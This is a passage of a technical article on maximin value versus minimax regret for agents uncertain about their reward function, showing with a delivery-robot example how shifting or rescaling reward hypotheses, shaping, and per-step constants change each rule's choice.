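# Minimax regret and maximin value when an agent is uncertain about its reward, and how each depends on reward units

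## How do the two rules choose when the correct reward is unknown?

Maximin value and minimax regret are rules for choosing an option when several reward functions are possible and nobody knows which is correct. Maximin value picks the option whose lowest value under any of those reward functions is highest. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between an option's value and the best value available under the same reward function. Both rules came from mathematical statistics around the middle of the twentieth century, chiefly from the work of Abraham Wald and Leonard J. Savage. Computer scientists later applied them to machines that have to act on an incomplete description of what their users want. The two rules can choose different options, and changing the units of one reward function can change their choices.

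### Policies, rewards and values

The usual model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (for a delivery robot, where it is and whether it still carries the parcel) and a set of actions. For every action in every state, it gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function, r(s, a), assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, smaller than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives one step later and 0.81 if two steps later.

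A policy, written π, is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation; it may randomise. Its value is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from following it. For a policy that does not randomise, the value of starting in state s satisfies

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ × (the average of V over the possible next states).

Under a given policy, the value V of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Averaging V over the possible starting states gives a single value for the policy.

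Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, also use an equivalent form of a policy's value that is easier to work with when the reward is uncertain. Let f(s, a) be the total discounted probability that an agent following policy π is in state s and takes action a. The value of π is the sum of f(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions. The frequencies f depend only on the policy and the environment, so changing the reward function changes the value of the agent's behaviour under π but not the behaviour itself.

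A reward hypothesis is a candidate for the correct reward function, and the reward set contains every hypothesis the agent considers possible. J_i(π) is the value of policy π if hypothesis i is correct. The menu is the set of policies the agent can choose from, and J_i* is the highest value any policy on the menu achieves under hypothesis i.

### Why a reward may be uncertain

An agent can learn how its environment behaves by observing it. Rewards are harder to learn because they express what a particular user wants, and outside special settings the agent cannot observe them. Regan and Boutilier call the observability of reward "a convenient fiction". They also explain that asking the user is not a simple solution, because a complete reward function needs a number for every action in every state, and people find it very hard to turn "good" and "bad" into exact numbers. People may also confuse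 a state's immediate reward with the value of what it leads to, for example by assigning reward to a doorway because of the room behind it. Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, similarly note that utility functions are often so large and complex that an automated decision aid has to decide before it knows the whole function.

Partial information about the reward may come as bounds from a user or an expert, for example that crossing a flower bed is at least as bad as a two-minute delay and no worse than a twenty-minute one. It can also come from observed behaviour. If we assume that a person behaves optimally, we can rule out any reward function under which another course of action would have served them better. Researchers call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning. A user can also answer questions. Regan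 and Boutilier ask whether the reward for some action in some state is at least b, and each answer tightens a lower or an upper bound. The question can be posed as a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, so the user need not think in numbers. In other procedures, people compare whole policies or sequences of states and actions.

All of these methods may leave many possible reward functions, without probabilities for them. Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, call this condition strict uncertainty, meaning that we know only that a utility function lies in a given set. We can't calculate an expected value under strict uncertainty, because that requires a probability for each reward function.

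### The two rules

Maximin value recommends a policy that attains

max over π of min over i of J_i(π).

Maximin value evaluates each policy under the reward hypothesis that gives it the lowest value, then chooses the policy for which that lowest value is highest.

Minimax regret starts from a different quantity. The regret of a policy under hypothesis i is J_i* − J_i(π), the value lost by not having followed the best policy for that hypothesis. It is zero for the best policy and positive for any worse one. The rule recommends a policy that attains

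min over π of max over i of [J_i* − J_i(π)].

The word "regret" here refers to a quantity, not a feeling. Savage (1972) preferred to call it "loss" in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954 and later revised. He thought "regret" was too charged with emotion and likely to suggest that the agent eventually finds out what it missed, which it may never do.

Each rule guarantees something about the policy it chooses, whichever reward hypothesis is correct. If the maximin value is 2, the maximin policy has an expected value of at least 2. If the minimax regret is 3, no available policy would have beaten the minimax regret policy by more than 3. The minimax regret policy can still have a very low value, provided that every alternative would have done nearly as badly.

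### A delivery robot with three policies

A robot has to bring a parcel to the far side of a garden. It can cut across the garden (Shortcut), go round by the road (Road), or stay where it is until someone opens the side gate (Wait). Its designers have left open two hypotheses about the correct reward. Under Hypothesis 1, speed matters most, and under Hypothesis 2, leaving the garden undisturbed matters most. The robot can choose only these three policies, not mixtures of them.

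| Policy | Value, Hyp. 1 | Value, Hyp. 2 | Lowest value | Regret, Hyp. 1 | Regret, Hyp. 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Road | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Wait | 2 | 2 | **2** | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The lowest values are −6 for Shortcut, 1 for Road and 2 for Wait, so maximin picks Wait. A policy's regret under each hypothesis is the best value under that hypothesis minus the policy's own value. The best value is 10 under Hypothesis 1 (from Shortcut) and 2 under Hypothesis 2 (from Wait). The largest regrets are 8 for Shortcut, 3 for Road and 8 for Wait, so minimax regret picks Road.

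Wait's lowest value is one point higher than Road's. If speed matters most, Wait yields 5 points less than Road, but this doesn't affect the maximin comparison because Road's value in that case, 7, is not its lowest. Under minimax regret, the large gain that Wait forgoes does count, and it ties Wait with Shortcut for last place.

### The adversary

Each rule can be read as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an opponent who knows that policy then picks the hypothesis. In the maximin game, the agent receives J_i(π), which the opponent tries to minimize. In the regret game, the opponent picks both a hypothesis and a rival policy, and tries to maximize the rival policy's value minus the agent's under that hypothesis. Regan and Boutilier call these two choices the witness reward function and the witness policy.

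In the robot's table, both opponents name Hypothesis 2 against Shortcut, but they differ against Road. The maximin opponent names Hypothesis 2, which lowers the value to 1, while the regret opponent names Hypothesis 1, under which Shortcut would have earned 3 more than Road. Against Wait, the maximin opponent's choice makes no difference, because the value is 2 under both hypotheses. The regret opponent again names Hypothesis 1, under which Shortcut would have earned 8 more than Wait. A hypothesis under which every policy does badly suits the maximin opponent but may be useless to the regret opponent, who needs some other policy to do well.

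The opponent is only a device for stating the rules. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) made Nature the opponent but conceded that Nature can hardly be said to want the experimenter to do badly. He thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did, because the experimenter does not know Nature's choice.

### Comparison with a prior

An agent that can assign probabilities to the hypotheses, called a prior, can instead choose the policy with the highest average value under that prior. If the robot gives Hypothesis 1 probability p, the average values are 16p − 6 for Shortcut, 6p + 1 for Road and 2 for Wait. Wait is best when p is below 1/6, Road when p is between 1/6 and 0.7, and Shortcut when p is above 0.7. At even odds, Road averages 4 and the other two average 2 each. Neither worst-case rule picks Shortcut, but it is the right choice for a robot that is fairly sure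 speed matters most.

When an agent averages over a prior, the policy with the highest average value also has the lowest average regret, because the average of J_i* does not depend on the policy. Maximizing value and minimizing regret can lead to different choices only when the agent uses the worst case instead of the average.

Randomising can improve the worst case, but it can never help under a prior because, as Savage points out, the average value of a mixture cannot exceed that of the best policy in it. Suppose the robot could also randomise among its three policies. Taking Shortcut with probability 0.2 and Road with probability 0.8 would give a value of 7.6 under Hypothesis 1 and −0.4 under Hypothesis 2. The regret would be 2.4 under both, which is lower than Road's 3, and no other mixture does better. Minimax regret would then pick this mixture instead of Road, while maximin would still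 pick Wait, because any chance of Shortcut or Road lowers the value under Hypothesis 2 below 2.

When mixtures are available, the worst-case rules are closely related to the prior-based rule. Wald proved that, under fairly weak conditions, a solution to his worst-case problem is also optimal under some prior, which he called the least favourable one. For the robot's regrets, that prior puts 0.7 on Hypothesis 1. Shortcut and Road tie at that probability, so a mixture of the two is also optimal. An agent that follows minimax regret therefore acts as though it held a definite prior, but that prior comes from the payoffs in the table rather than from evidence about what the user wants.

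### Wald's proposal

Wald studied statistical decisions in which the unknown is a probability distribution. In one of his examples, an inspector has to accept or reject a lot of manufactured goods without knowing what proportion is defective. The inspector can examine a sample, but each examination costs something. Wald used the term "decision function" for a complete plan for sampling and deciding. The risk of a plan, for a given true distribution, is the expected loss from a wrong final decision plus the expected cost of the observations. His minimax solution is the plan with the smallest maximum risk over all the distributions that might be true.

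If value is the negative of risk, minimizing the maximum risk is the same as maximizing the minimum value. Wald's "minimax" rule is therefore called maximin when the quantities are rewards. Replacing the unknown distribution with the reward hypothesis extends the rule to an unknown reward.

By Wald's account, the idea dates from his 1939 paper, and he recognised its connection to game theory in 1945. He never argued for it at length. In his 1950 book, he wrote that the minimax solution seems, in general, reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it. He also gave a purely mathematical reason, which is that the theory of such solutions helps to prove other results. In *From Wald to Savage* (2011), a history of the period, Giocoli finds the same mild recommendation in the 1939 paper and describes Wald's commitment to the rule as incomplete.

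### Savage's variant, and what he thought of it

Minimax regret entered the literature through *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), Savage's review of Wald's book. As Giocoli explains, Savage defined the loss of an act in a given state of the world as the most that any act could have earned in that state, minus what this act earns. This loss is regret, with states in place of reward hypotheses. Savage then stated the minimax principle in terms of this loss, believing that he was explaining Wald's ideas.

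Savage had some reason to attribute the regret rule to Wald, who treated problems as typical when the best attainable income is zero in every state. In the notation used here, J_i* = 0 for every i, so regret is −J_i(π) and the two rules coincide. Savage reports in his 1954 book that Wald, in conversation, disclaimed the regret rule, called it Savage's invention and was tentatively sympathetic to it. Savage thought he deserved little or no credit for originality.

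He insisted, however, that the two versions differ and that the one based on income alone is unacceptable. The review, as quoted by Giocoli, states that "no serious justification for it has ever been suggested". The book illustrates the problem with a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1 unit in either case. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury worth −10 if it is not. The worst values are −1 and −10, so maximin favours throwing the ladder away, which seems prudent. But suppose the owner can test the ladder for free, and the test is right 95 per cent of the time. Following the test has a value of −1.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.90 if it is sound. Its worst value is still below −1, so maximin favours throwing the ladder away whatever the test shows, and would do so for any test that is not infallible. Minimax regret favours following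 the test, because its largest regret is only 0.45, compared with 2 for always discarding the ladder.

This is a case for minimax regret over maximin value, but it leaves open whether anyone should use either rule. Regan and Boutilier write that Savage suggested minimax regret without endorsing it, but in 1951 he defended it as a compromise for groups whose members share the same aims but disagree about probabilities. The rule requires that "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion shall be as small as possible". When the reward is uncertain, by contrast, the probabilities are settled and the aims are in doubt. Savage kept his defence in 1954, though he also called the group rule flagrantly undemocratic, because it gives an opinion the same weight however many people hold it.

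Savage's 1954 book gives a narrower defense of the minimax rule for a single person. Savage imagines an adviser who urges a different act because of long experience or a broker's tip. The person can reply that the minimax act cannot lose more than a known amount, while the adviser's act might lose many times as much. Savage found this reply persuasive when the guaranteed maximum loss is small and the person's own probabilities are vague. He thought such cases were common because a cheap observation can often reduce the maximum loss.

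Savage wrote that a "categorical defense" of the minimax rule was out of the question. In one of his examples, someone offers to bet at even money that the internal combustion engine will be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Taking the bet and refusing it each have a largest regret of one stake. Tossing a coin to decide halves that regret, so the rule recommends the coin, though Savage expected his readers in 1954 to regard a bet against obsolescence as a very sound investment. In another example, an unknown proportion is estimated from a very large sample. The ordinary estimate, which is the proportion in the sample, has a worst-case loss only 0.64 per cent above that of the minimax estimate, and it does better whenever the true proportion is more than about 0.04 away from one half. Most people would prefer the ordinary estimate, and Savage concluded that the minimax rule is "at best a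 rule of thumb".

His opinion of the minimax rules fell further. The first half of the 1954 book set out a theory in which a rational person holds subjective probabilities and maximises expected utility, and Savage came to think that this theory left little use for the minimax rules. By 1961, as Giocoli records, he was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure", and his preface to the 1972 edition lists minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of the statisticians he had once hoped to vindicate. Regan and Boutilier's description fits these later views, but in the early 1950s he did recommend minimax regret, within limits, as a practical expedient.

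## What happens when one reward hypothesis is shifted or rescaled?

Maximin value and minimax regret both compare numbers across hypotheses. To find Road's lowest value, the robot compares 7 under Hypothesis 1 with 1 under Hypothesis 2, and to find Road's largest regret, it compares 3 with 1. These comparisons assume that a point under one hypothesis is worth as much as a point under the other, but nothing about the delivery robot guarantees that. Its designers may have scored the speed hypothesis in minutes saved and the garden hypothesis in plants left standing, and they could have set either scale's zero point anywhere.

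A change of units under hypothesis i replaces the value J_i(π) of every policy with

J_i′(π) = a_i J_i(π) + b_i, where a_i is positive.

Here a_i is the scale and b_i is the offset. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, uses a scale of 1.8 and an offset of 32.

Such a change preserves the ranking of policies under hypothesis i, because multiplying J_i(π) and J_i(ρ) by the same positive number and adding the same constant to both doesn't change which is higher, for any two policies π and ρ. The best policy under each hypothesis therefore stays the best, so an agent that knew which hypothesis was correct would behave the same way before and after the change. Only an agent that must weigh the hypotheses against each other might behave differently.

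### How offsets and scales enter each rule

Since the best policy under hypothesis i stays the best, its value follows the same formula as all the others and becomes a_i J_i* + b_i. The new regret of policy π is

(a_i J_i* + b_i) − (a_i J_i(π) + b_i) = a_i [J_i* − J_i(π)].

Regret is a difference between two values, so the offset b_i cancels and the scale a_i remains. Minimax regret picks the policy that minimises the largest of these rescaled regrets, so the offsets don't affect its choice. Maximin picks the policy that maximises the smallest of the values a_i J_i(π) + b_i, where the offsets don't cancel. Using different offsets or different scales for different hypotheses can therefore change its choice. One of the axioms for decision rules that the mathematician John Milnor proposed in 1954 requires that adding constants in this way not affect the rule's choice.

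Rescaling and shifting all hypotheses in the same way affects neither rule. If every value under every hypothesis is multiplied by the same positive number a and then increased by the same b, each policy's lowest value changes in the same way, and its largest regret is multiplied by a. Both measures therefore rank the policies as before. For example, converting every value from euros to cents changes neither ranking, but converting the values under only one hypothesis may change them.

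### Shifting Hypothesis 1

Suppose the designers subtract the same amount from every policy's value under Hypothesis 1, the speed hypothesis. The robot must still choose one of its three policies without randomising.

| Offset added to Hyp. 1 | Lowest value, Shortcut | Lowest value, Road | Lowest value, Wait | Maximin picks | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 1 | **2** | Wait | Road |
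| −10 | −6 | **−3** | −8 | Road | Road |
| −20 | **−10** | −13 | −18 | Shortcut | Road |

Maximin switches from Wait to Road when the reduction passes 1, and from Road to Shortcut when it passes 13, so a suitable offset can produce any of the three recommendations. With a reduction of 20, every policy has its lowest value under Hypothesis 1, so maximin picks the fastest policy. The garden no longer affects the choice, although nobody has learned anything about whether it matters. Minimax regret picks Road throughout, because the regrets under Hypothesis 1 stay at 0 for Shortcut, 3 for Road and 8 for Wait.

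Maximin's choice depends only on the difference between the two offsets. Adding 10 to Hypothesis 2 leads to the same choice as subtracting 10 from Hypothesis 1, because the two resulting tables differ by 10 in every entry.

### Rescaling Hypothesis 2

Now suppose the designers keep the original zeros but measure the garden hypothesis in a different unit.

| Hyp. 2 multiplied by | Largest regret, Shortcut | Largest regret, Road | Largest regret, Wait | Minimax regret picks | Maximin picks |
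|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.8** | 3 | 8 | Shortcut | Wait |
| 1 | 8 | **3** | 8 | Road | Wait |
| 10 | 80 | 10 | **8** | Wait | Road |

Minimax regret picks Shortcut when the multiplier is below 0.375, Road when it is between 0.375 and 8, and Wait when it is above 8. A modest error in the unit does not change the choice here, but only because the robot has three policies and cannot mix them. If it can randomise, every change in the relative scale changes the recommended mixture in this example. In the original units, the minimax regret policy takes Shortcut with probability 0.2 and Road otherwise. Doubling Hypothesis 2 cuts the probability of Shortcut to about 0.06, and at a multiplier of 3 it reaches zero. Above 3, the robot mixes Road with Wait.

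Multiplying the rewards under the garden hypothesis by 10 also moves the two rules in opposite directions. Minimax regret moves to Wait, the best policy for the garden, while maximin moves away from Wait towards a policy that is faster but worse for the garden.

Under minimax regret, raising a hypothesis's scale can only move the choice towards policies with less regret under that hypothesis, ties aside. Suppose the rule picked policy π before we raised the scale of hypothesis i, and policy ρ has more regret than π under i. If π's largest regret after the increase comes from i, then ρ's largest regret is higher still. If it comes from another hypothesis, π's largest regret is the same as before, while ρ's has not fallen and was already at least as high as π's. In both cases, ρ's largest regret is still no lower than π's.

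This argument works because regret is never negative. Values can have either sign, so a larger scale has no fixed effect on maximin. Multiplying a value by 10 raises it if it is positive, which makes it less likely to be the policy's lowest, and lowers it if it is negative, which makes it more likely to be the lowest. Subtracting 10 from every value in the robot's original table changes neither rule's choice, but the values under Hypothesis 2 become −16, −9 and −8. Multiplying these new values by 10 leaves maximin at Wait, and multiplying them by 0.1 moves it to Shortcut. In the original table, where Road and Wait had positive values under Hypothesis 2, multiplying by 10 moved maximin to Road and multiplying by 0.1 left it at Wait.

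When a hypothesis is scaled up far enough, maximin rules out policies with negative values under it and uses the other hypotheses to choose among those with positive values. Scaling a hypothesis down towards zero need not remove its influence. If the garden hypothesis is scaled to a millionth of its original size, the lowest values of Road and Wait are one millionth and two millionths, so maximin still picks Wait. Minimax regret would pick Shortcut, because the garden hypothesis would no longer affect its choice at that scale.

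An agent that averages over a prior is also unaffected by offsets, because an offset adds the same amount to every policy's average. Rescaling a hypothesis affects the agent's choice in the same way as changing that hypothesis's probability, so choosing a unit carelessly has the same effect as misjudging the probability. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, multiplying the rewards in Hypothesis 2 by 10 has the same effect as lowering the probability of Hypothesis 1 from 1/2 to 1/11, and the robot switches from Road to Wait.

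### Minimax regret as maximin with every best value at zero

Minimax regret is itself maximin with a particular set of offsets. Leave the scales at 1 and let b_i = −J_i*, so that the best policy under each hypothesis has a value of zero. The new value of any policy is

J_i′(π) = J_i(π) − J_i*,

which is the negative of its regret. The lowest of these values is the negative of the policy's largest regret. Maximising the lowest value is therefore the same as minimising the largest regret, which proves the equivalence.

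For the robot, this means subtracting 10 from Hypothesis 1 and 2 from Hypothesis 2. The values become 0 and −8 for Shortcut, −3 and −1 for Road, and −8 and 0 for Wait. The lowest values are −8, −3 and −8, so maximin picks Road, as minimax regret did in the original table.

Under minimax regret, the zero for each reward hypothesis is the value of the best available policy. If the designers add a constant to a hypothesis, this zero moves by the same amount, so the regrets don't change. The drawback is that the zero can change when policies are added or removed.

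### Any weakly Pareto-optimal policy can be a maximin choice

A policy is weakly Pareto-optimal if no other policy on the menu beats it under every hypothesis. Offsets alone can make any such policy π† a maximin choice. With the scales left at 1 and offsets b_i = −J_i(π†), π† has a value of zero under every hypothesis, and any other policy π has value J_i(π) − J_i(π†). If the lowest of these differences were above zero, π would beat π† under every hypothesis, and π† would not be weakly Pareto-optimal. So no policy's lowest value can exceed zero, which π† attains.

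All three of the robot's policies are weakly Pareto-optimal, so offsets can make any of them the maximin choice. Subtracting 10 from Hypothesis 1 and adding 6 to Hypothesis 2 makes it Shortcut, which then has a value of zero under both hypotheses, while Road falls to −3 and Wait to −8 under Hypothesis 1. Subtracting 7 from Hypothesis 1 and 1 from Hypothesis 2 makes it Road. Subtracting 2 from both makes it Wait, which is also the choice without any offsets.

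Whatever the offsets, maximin recommends only weakly Pareto-optimal policies, meaning those that no alternative beats under every hypothesis. Suppose the robot could also wander round the road twice, for a value of 5 under Hypothesis 1 and 0 under Hypothesis 2. Road beats this policy under both hypotheses, and still does after any shift or positive rescaling of either one, so Road's lowest value is always higher than the wandering policy's. Among weakly Pareto-optimal policies, the offsets can determine which one maximin recommends.

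*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) considers a robot that infers what its designer meant from an imperfect reward function. The paper describes each situation by a list of features, such as terrain types, and a reward hypothesis assigns a weight to each feature. The robot samples many sets of weights and looks for the route with the highest reward under the worst set. Suppose it must choose between two actions, and we shift the features so that the second action's features are all zero. The second action then has a value of zero under every hypothesis, so the robot picks it unless the first action is better under every sampled set of weights. If we instead set the first action's features to zero, the shift favours the first action in the same way. The zero of a feature is usually arbitrary, and the paper concludes that "Rewards need a reference point."

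Shifting the features by a fixed amount changes each option's value by the weights times the shift. The weights differ between hypotheses, so the offsets do too, as in the proof. The shift doesn't change which option has the highest expected reward, as *Inverse Reward Design* notes, and it wouldn't change the option selected by minimax regret either.

### Choosing scales to obtain a minimax regret policy

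Rescaling the reward hypotheses can similarly make any weakly Pareto-optimal policy a minimax regret choice, provided it has positive regret under every hypothesis. Let π† be such a policy, and multiply the reward under each hypothesis i by a_i = 1/[J_i* − J_i(π†)]. The rescaled regret of π† is then 1 under every hypothesis. If another policy had a largest rescaled regret below 1, its original regret would be smaller than that of π† under every hypothesis, so its value would be higher under every hypothesis. No such policy exists, because π† is weakly Pareto-optimal. The lowest attainable largest rescaled regret is therefore 1, and π† is a minimax regret choice.

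Road has regrets of 3 and 1, so its scales are 1/3 and 1. The largest rescaled regrets are 8 for Shortcut, 1 for Road and 8/3 for Wait.

The proof requires positive regret under every hypothesis, and avoiding division by zero is not the only reason. A fourth policy, Trample, is as fast as Shortcut but does more damage, with values of 10 and −8 under Hypotheses 1 and 2. It is weakly Pareto-optimal because no policy exceeds 10 under Hypothesis 1. Its regrets are 0 and 10, compared with 0 and 8 for Shortcut. Shortcut's largest regret is smaller than Trample's at any positive scales, so minimax regret never picks Trample. Maximin can pick Trample, in a tie with Shortcut, if we subtract 10 from the values under Hypothesis 1 and add 8 to those under Hypothesis 2.

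Rescaling can still lead to some policies that have zero regret under one hypothesis. The rescaled table above leads to both Shortcut and Wait. But if the robot can randomise, no positive scale makes it take Shortcut with certainty, because adding a small chance of Road always reduces the largest regret. The probability of Shortcut approaches 1 only as the scale of the garden hypothesis approaches zero.

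### The same formulas in multi-objective optimisation

Researchers who optimise several objectives at once use these formulas on purpose. Weighted Chebyshev scalarisation (also spelled Tchebycheff) turns a list of non-negative losses f_1, …, f_M into a single number,

the largest of p_1 f_1(x), …, p_M f_M(x),

and looks for the option x that minimises it. The weights p_i are non-negative and add up to 1. If each loss is the regret under one hypothesis, the problem is minimax regret with p_i as the scales. Dividing all scales by their sum makes them add up to 1 and, being a common change, does not affect the choice.

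A lemma in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that an option is weakly Pareto-optimal if and only if it minimises the weighted Chebyshev loss for some set of weights. The lemma allows a weight of zero, so it covers even Trample, which ties with Shortcut at zero regret when all the weight is on Hypothesis 1. Scaling the garden hypothesis by zero is not a change of units, though, because it discards the hypothesis.

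The offsets in the maximin proof set each objective's zero point, while the scales stay equal. Minimax regret instead measures each objective from its own best value and lets the scales vary.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) applies Chebyshev scalarisation to reinforcement learning. Its algorithm, TchRL, trains one main policy for a given list of weights. For each objective, it also maintains an auxiliary policy that tracks the best policy for that objective alone. It needs these because its loss is a weighted regret, measured as the shortfall from each objective's best value. The auxiliary policies correspond to the witness policies in Regan and Boutilier's game.

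Multi-objective researchers prefer this method to a weighted sum because it can find policies that no weighted sum ranks first. Suppose the robot had a fourth policy, worth 4 under Hypothesis 1 and 1.5 under Hypothesis 2. None of the three original policies beats it under both hypotheses, yet no weighted average of the two values ranks it first. Its average exceeds Road's only when the weight on Hypothesis 1 is below 1/7, and Wait's only when that weight is above 1/5, so no weight meets both conditions. Chebyshev weights can still select it. Enumerating these weights yields every weakly Pareto-optimal policy if the algorithm solves each resulting problem exactly.

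In multi-objective work, the weights express how much someone cares about each objective, and varying them helps explore the trade-offs. A designer who writes down several reward hypotheses also sets weights through the units, perhaps without realising it, and these weights affect the result just as deliberate ones would.

### How much freedom a reward function leaves

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that two reward functions rank every policy in a given Markov decision process the same way if and only if their policy values satisfy J_1 = a J_2 + b for some positive a and some b. In a sequential problem, then, knowing how a reward function ranks all policies leaves only the offset and scale of its policy values undetermined. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a linear function of the visit frequencies introduced earlier, and two linear functions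 give the same order only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

Knowing more about someone's preferences does not necessarily remove this freedom to shift and rescale the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider someone who can state a preference between any two gambles over trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions). Even all of these preferences together do not determine the offset or scale of the return, which is the total discounted reward of a trajectory. Some models of noisy comparison do fix the scale, which matters for learned reward models.

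Poorer information leaves more than the reward's units uncertain. Someone who observes only optimal behaviour learns which policy is best but little about the values of the others. For example, an observed preference for Shortcut fits values of 10, 7 and 2 for Shortcut, Road and Wait, but it also fits 10, 9.9 and −50. Road's regret is 3 under the first set of values and 0.1 under the second. No offset or scale turns one set into the other, so they are different hypotheses, and a reward set should contain both.

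### Shaping as a source of offsets

Engineers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, for example a small bonus for moving closer to a goal. This practice is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that preserves the best policy, and traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that lack this form. The engineer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state and is zero wherever an episode ends. Each move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

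γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory s_0, s_1, s_2, …, the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + …

The potential of every state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except −Φ(s_0). If the starting state is random, each policy's value changes by minus the average potential of the starting states. No policy can influence where it starts, so potential-based shaping adds the same offset to every policy's value.

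Ng and colleagues also give methods for building potentials from the distance to a goal. Suppose an engineer shapes the robot's Hypothesis 2 by setting Φ to minus the distance to the far side of the garden, and the robot starts 10 metres away. Every policy's value under Hypothesis 2 rises by 10. Even a robot that stands still forever receives 10(1 − γ) at each step, for a total of 10. The lowest values are now 4 for Shortcut, 7 for Road and 2 for Wait, so the maximin choice changes from Wait to Road, even though the shaping was meant to aid learning without changing behaviour.

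The offset also depends on where the robot is. When the robot is 4 metres from the far side, the same shaping adds 4 to the value of every remaining route. If the robot reapplied maximin along the way, it would use a different offset at each point, although the unshaped hypothesis had none. The shaping doesn't change regret at any point, because it raises the best value from that point by the same amount as the value of every other route.

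Potential shaping can add any constant b to the value of every policy. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does this with a potential of −b at the starting states and zero elsewhere. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that potential shaping and positive scaling of the reward correspond exactly to changes of offset and scale in the return.

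### Constants paid at every step

A simpler source of offsets is a constant c added to the reward at every step, such as a running cost. If the process never ends, every policy collects

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 per step subtracts 10 from every policy's value, and a penalty of 2 subtracts 20. If the designers applied these penalties under Hypothesis 1 only, the first would switch maximin's choice to Road and the second would switch it to Shortcut, as in the table of offsets. With γ = 0.99, penalties of 0.1 and 0.2 would be enough, because a constant penalty per step adds up to a larger offset when the agent discounts the future less.

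The result changes when the agent's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts. Adding a constant c to the reward at each step adds c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) to the return of a T-step episode, and the magnitude of this amount grows with T. Suppose Shortcut takes 5 steps, Road takes 10 and Wait takes 20, with γ = 0.9, and the designers add a positive constant to each step's reward under Hypothesis 1.

| Policy | Steps | Value, Hyp. 1 | With 2 added per step | With 3 added per step |
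|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 5 | **10** | 18.2 | 22.3 |
| Road | 10 | 7 | **20.0** | 26.5 |
| Wait | 20 | 2 | 19.6 | **28.4** |

The best policy under Hypothesis 1 changes from Shortcut to Road when the designers add 2 per step, and to Wait when they add 3, because the robot earns more by staying out longer. The constant changes what the hypothesis rewards, not just its units, so minimax regret doesn't protect against it. With 2 added per step, Wait's largest regret is less than 0.5 and Road's is 1, so the minimax regret choice changes from Road to Wait. Adding the same constant under both hypotheses wouldn't solve the problem, because longer policies would still gain more.

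The rules for shaping explain the difference. Adding a constant c to the reward at each step is potential-based shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. This is valid when the process never ends. When episodes end, the potential must be zero at the final state, which a constant potential violates. If the robot kept collecting the constant forever after delivering its parcel, the offset would again be the full c/(1 − γ).

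*Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) describes the same effect as a nuisance in training. Adding a constant offset to every reward leaves the variance of the rewards unchanged but can greatly change the size of the returns. A learning system then has to estimate how long an episode will last, and with a large offset this can dominate the rest of the task.

### Where different scales come from

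Multiplying every reward in a hypothesis by a positive number multiplies every policy's value by the same number. The scale of these values can differ by many orders of magnitude in practice, as Schaul and colleagues found for total scores in 57 Atari video games, a standard test for learning agents. Reward size, reward frequency and episode length all contributed to the differences. The robot's minimax regret choice becomes Wait once the garden hypothesis's rewards are multiplied by more than 8. If hypotheses differed in scale as much as the Atari scores, minimax regret would often choose the policy favored by the hypothesis with the largest scale.

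Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour meet the same problem when they compare their results. In *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021) inferred hospital clinicians' goals from the treatments they gave. Since a reward can be "arbitrarily shifted and scaled" without changing the best policy, the researchers had to choose a scale for each model before comparing them. In simulation, they could choose the scale that brought each model closest to the true reward. The hospital data contained no true reward, so they used a convention that gave the models similar ranges. The claim about shifts holds only if treatment does not affect how long an episode lasts.

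The table shows how each change affects each rule. "Can change" means that the recommendation changes for some reward sets, but not necessarily all.

| Change | Maximin value | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Same offset and same scale under every hypothesis | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Separate offsets, common scale | Can change | Unchanged |
| Separate scales, common offset | Can change | Can change |
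| Separate offsets and separate scales | Can change | Can change |
| Potential-based shaping of one hypothesis | Can change | Unchanged |
| Constant per step under one hypothesis, process never ends | Can change | Unchanged |
| Constant per step, episode length depends on the policy | Can change | Can change |

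## Which normalisations remove arbitrary units, and what does each assume?

Designers who have no natural unit for their reward hypotheses can adopt a convention that sets one. Such a normalisation chooses a zero z_i and a unit u_i for each hypothesis and replaces every policy's value with

[J_i(π) − z_i] / u_i.

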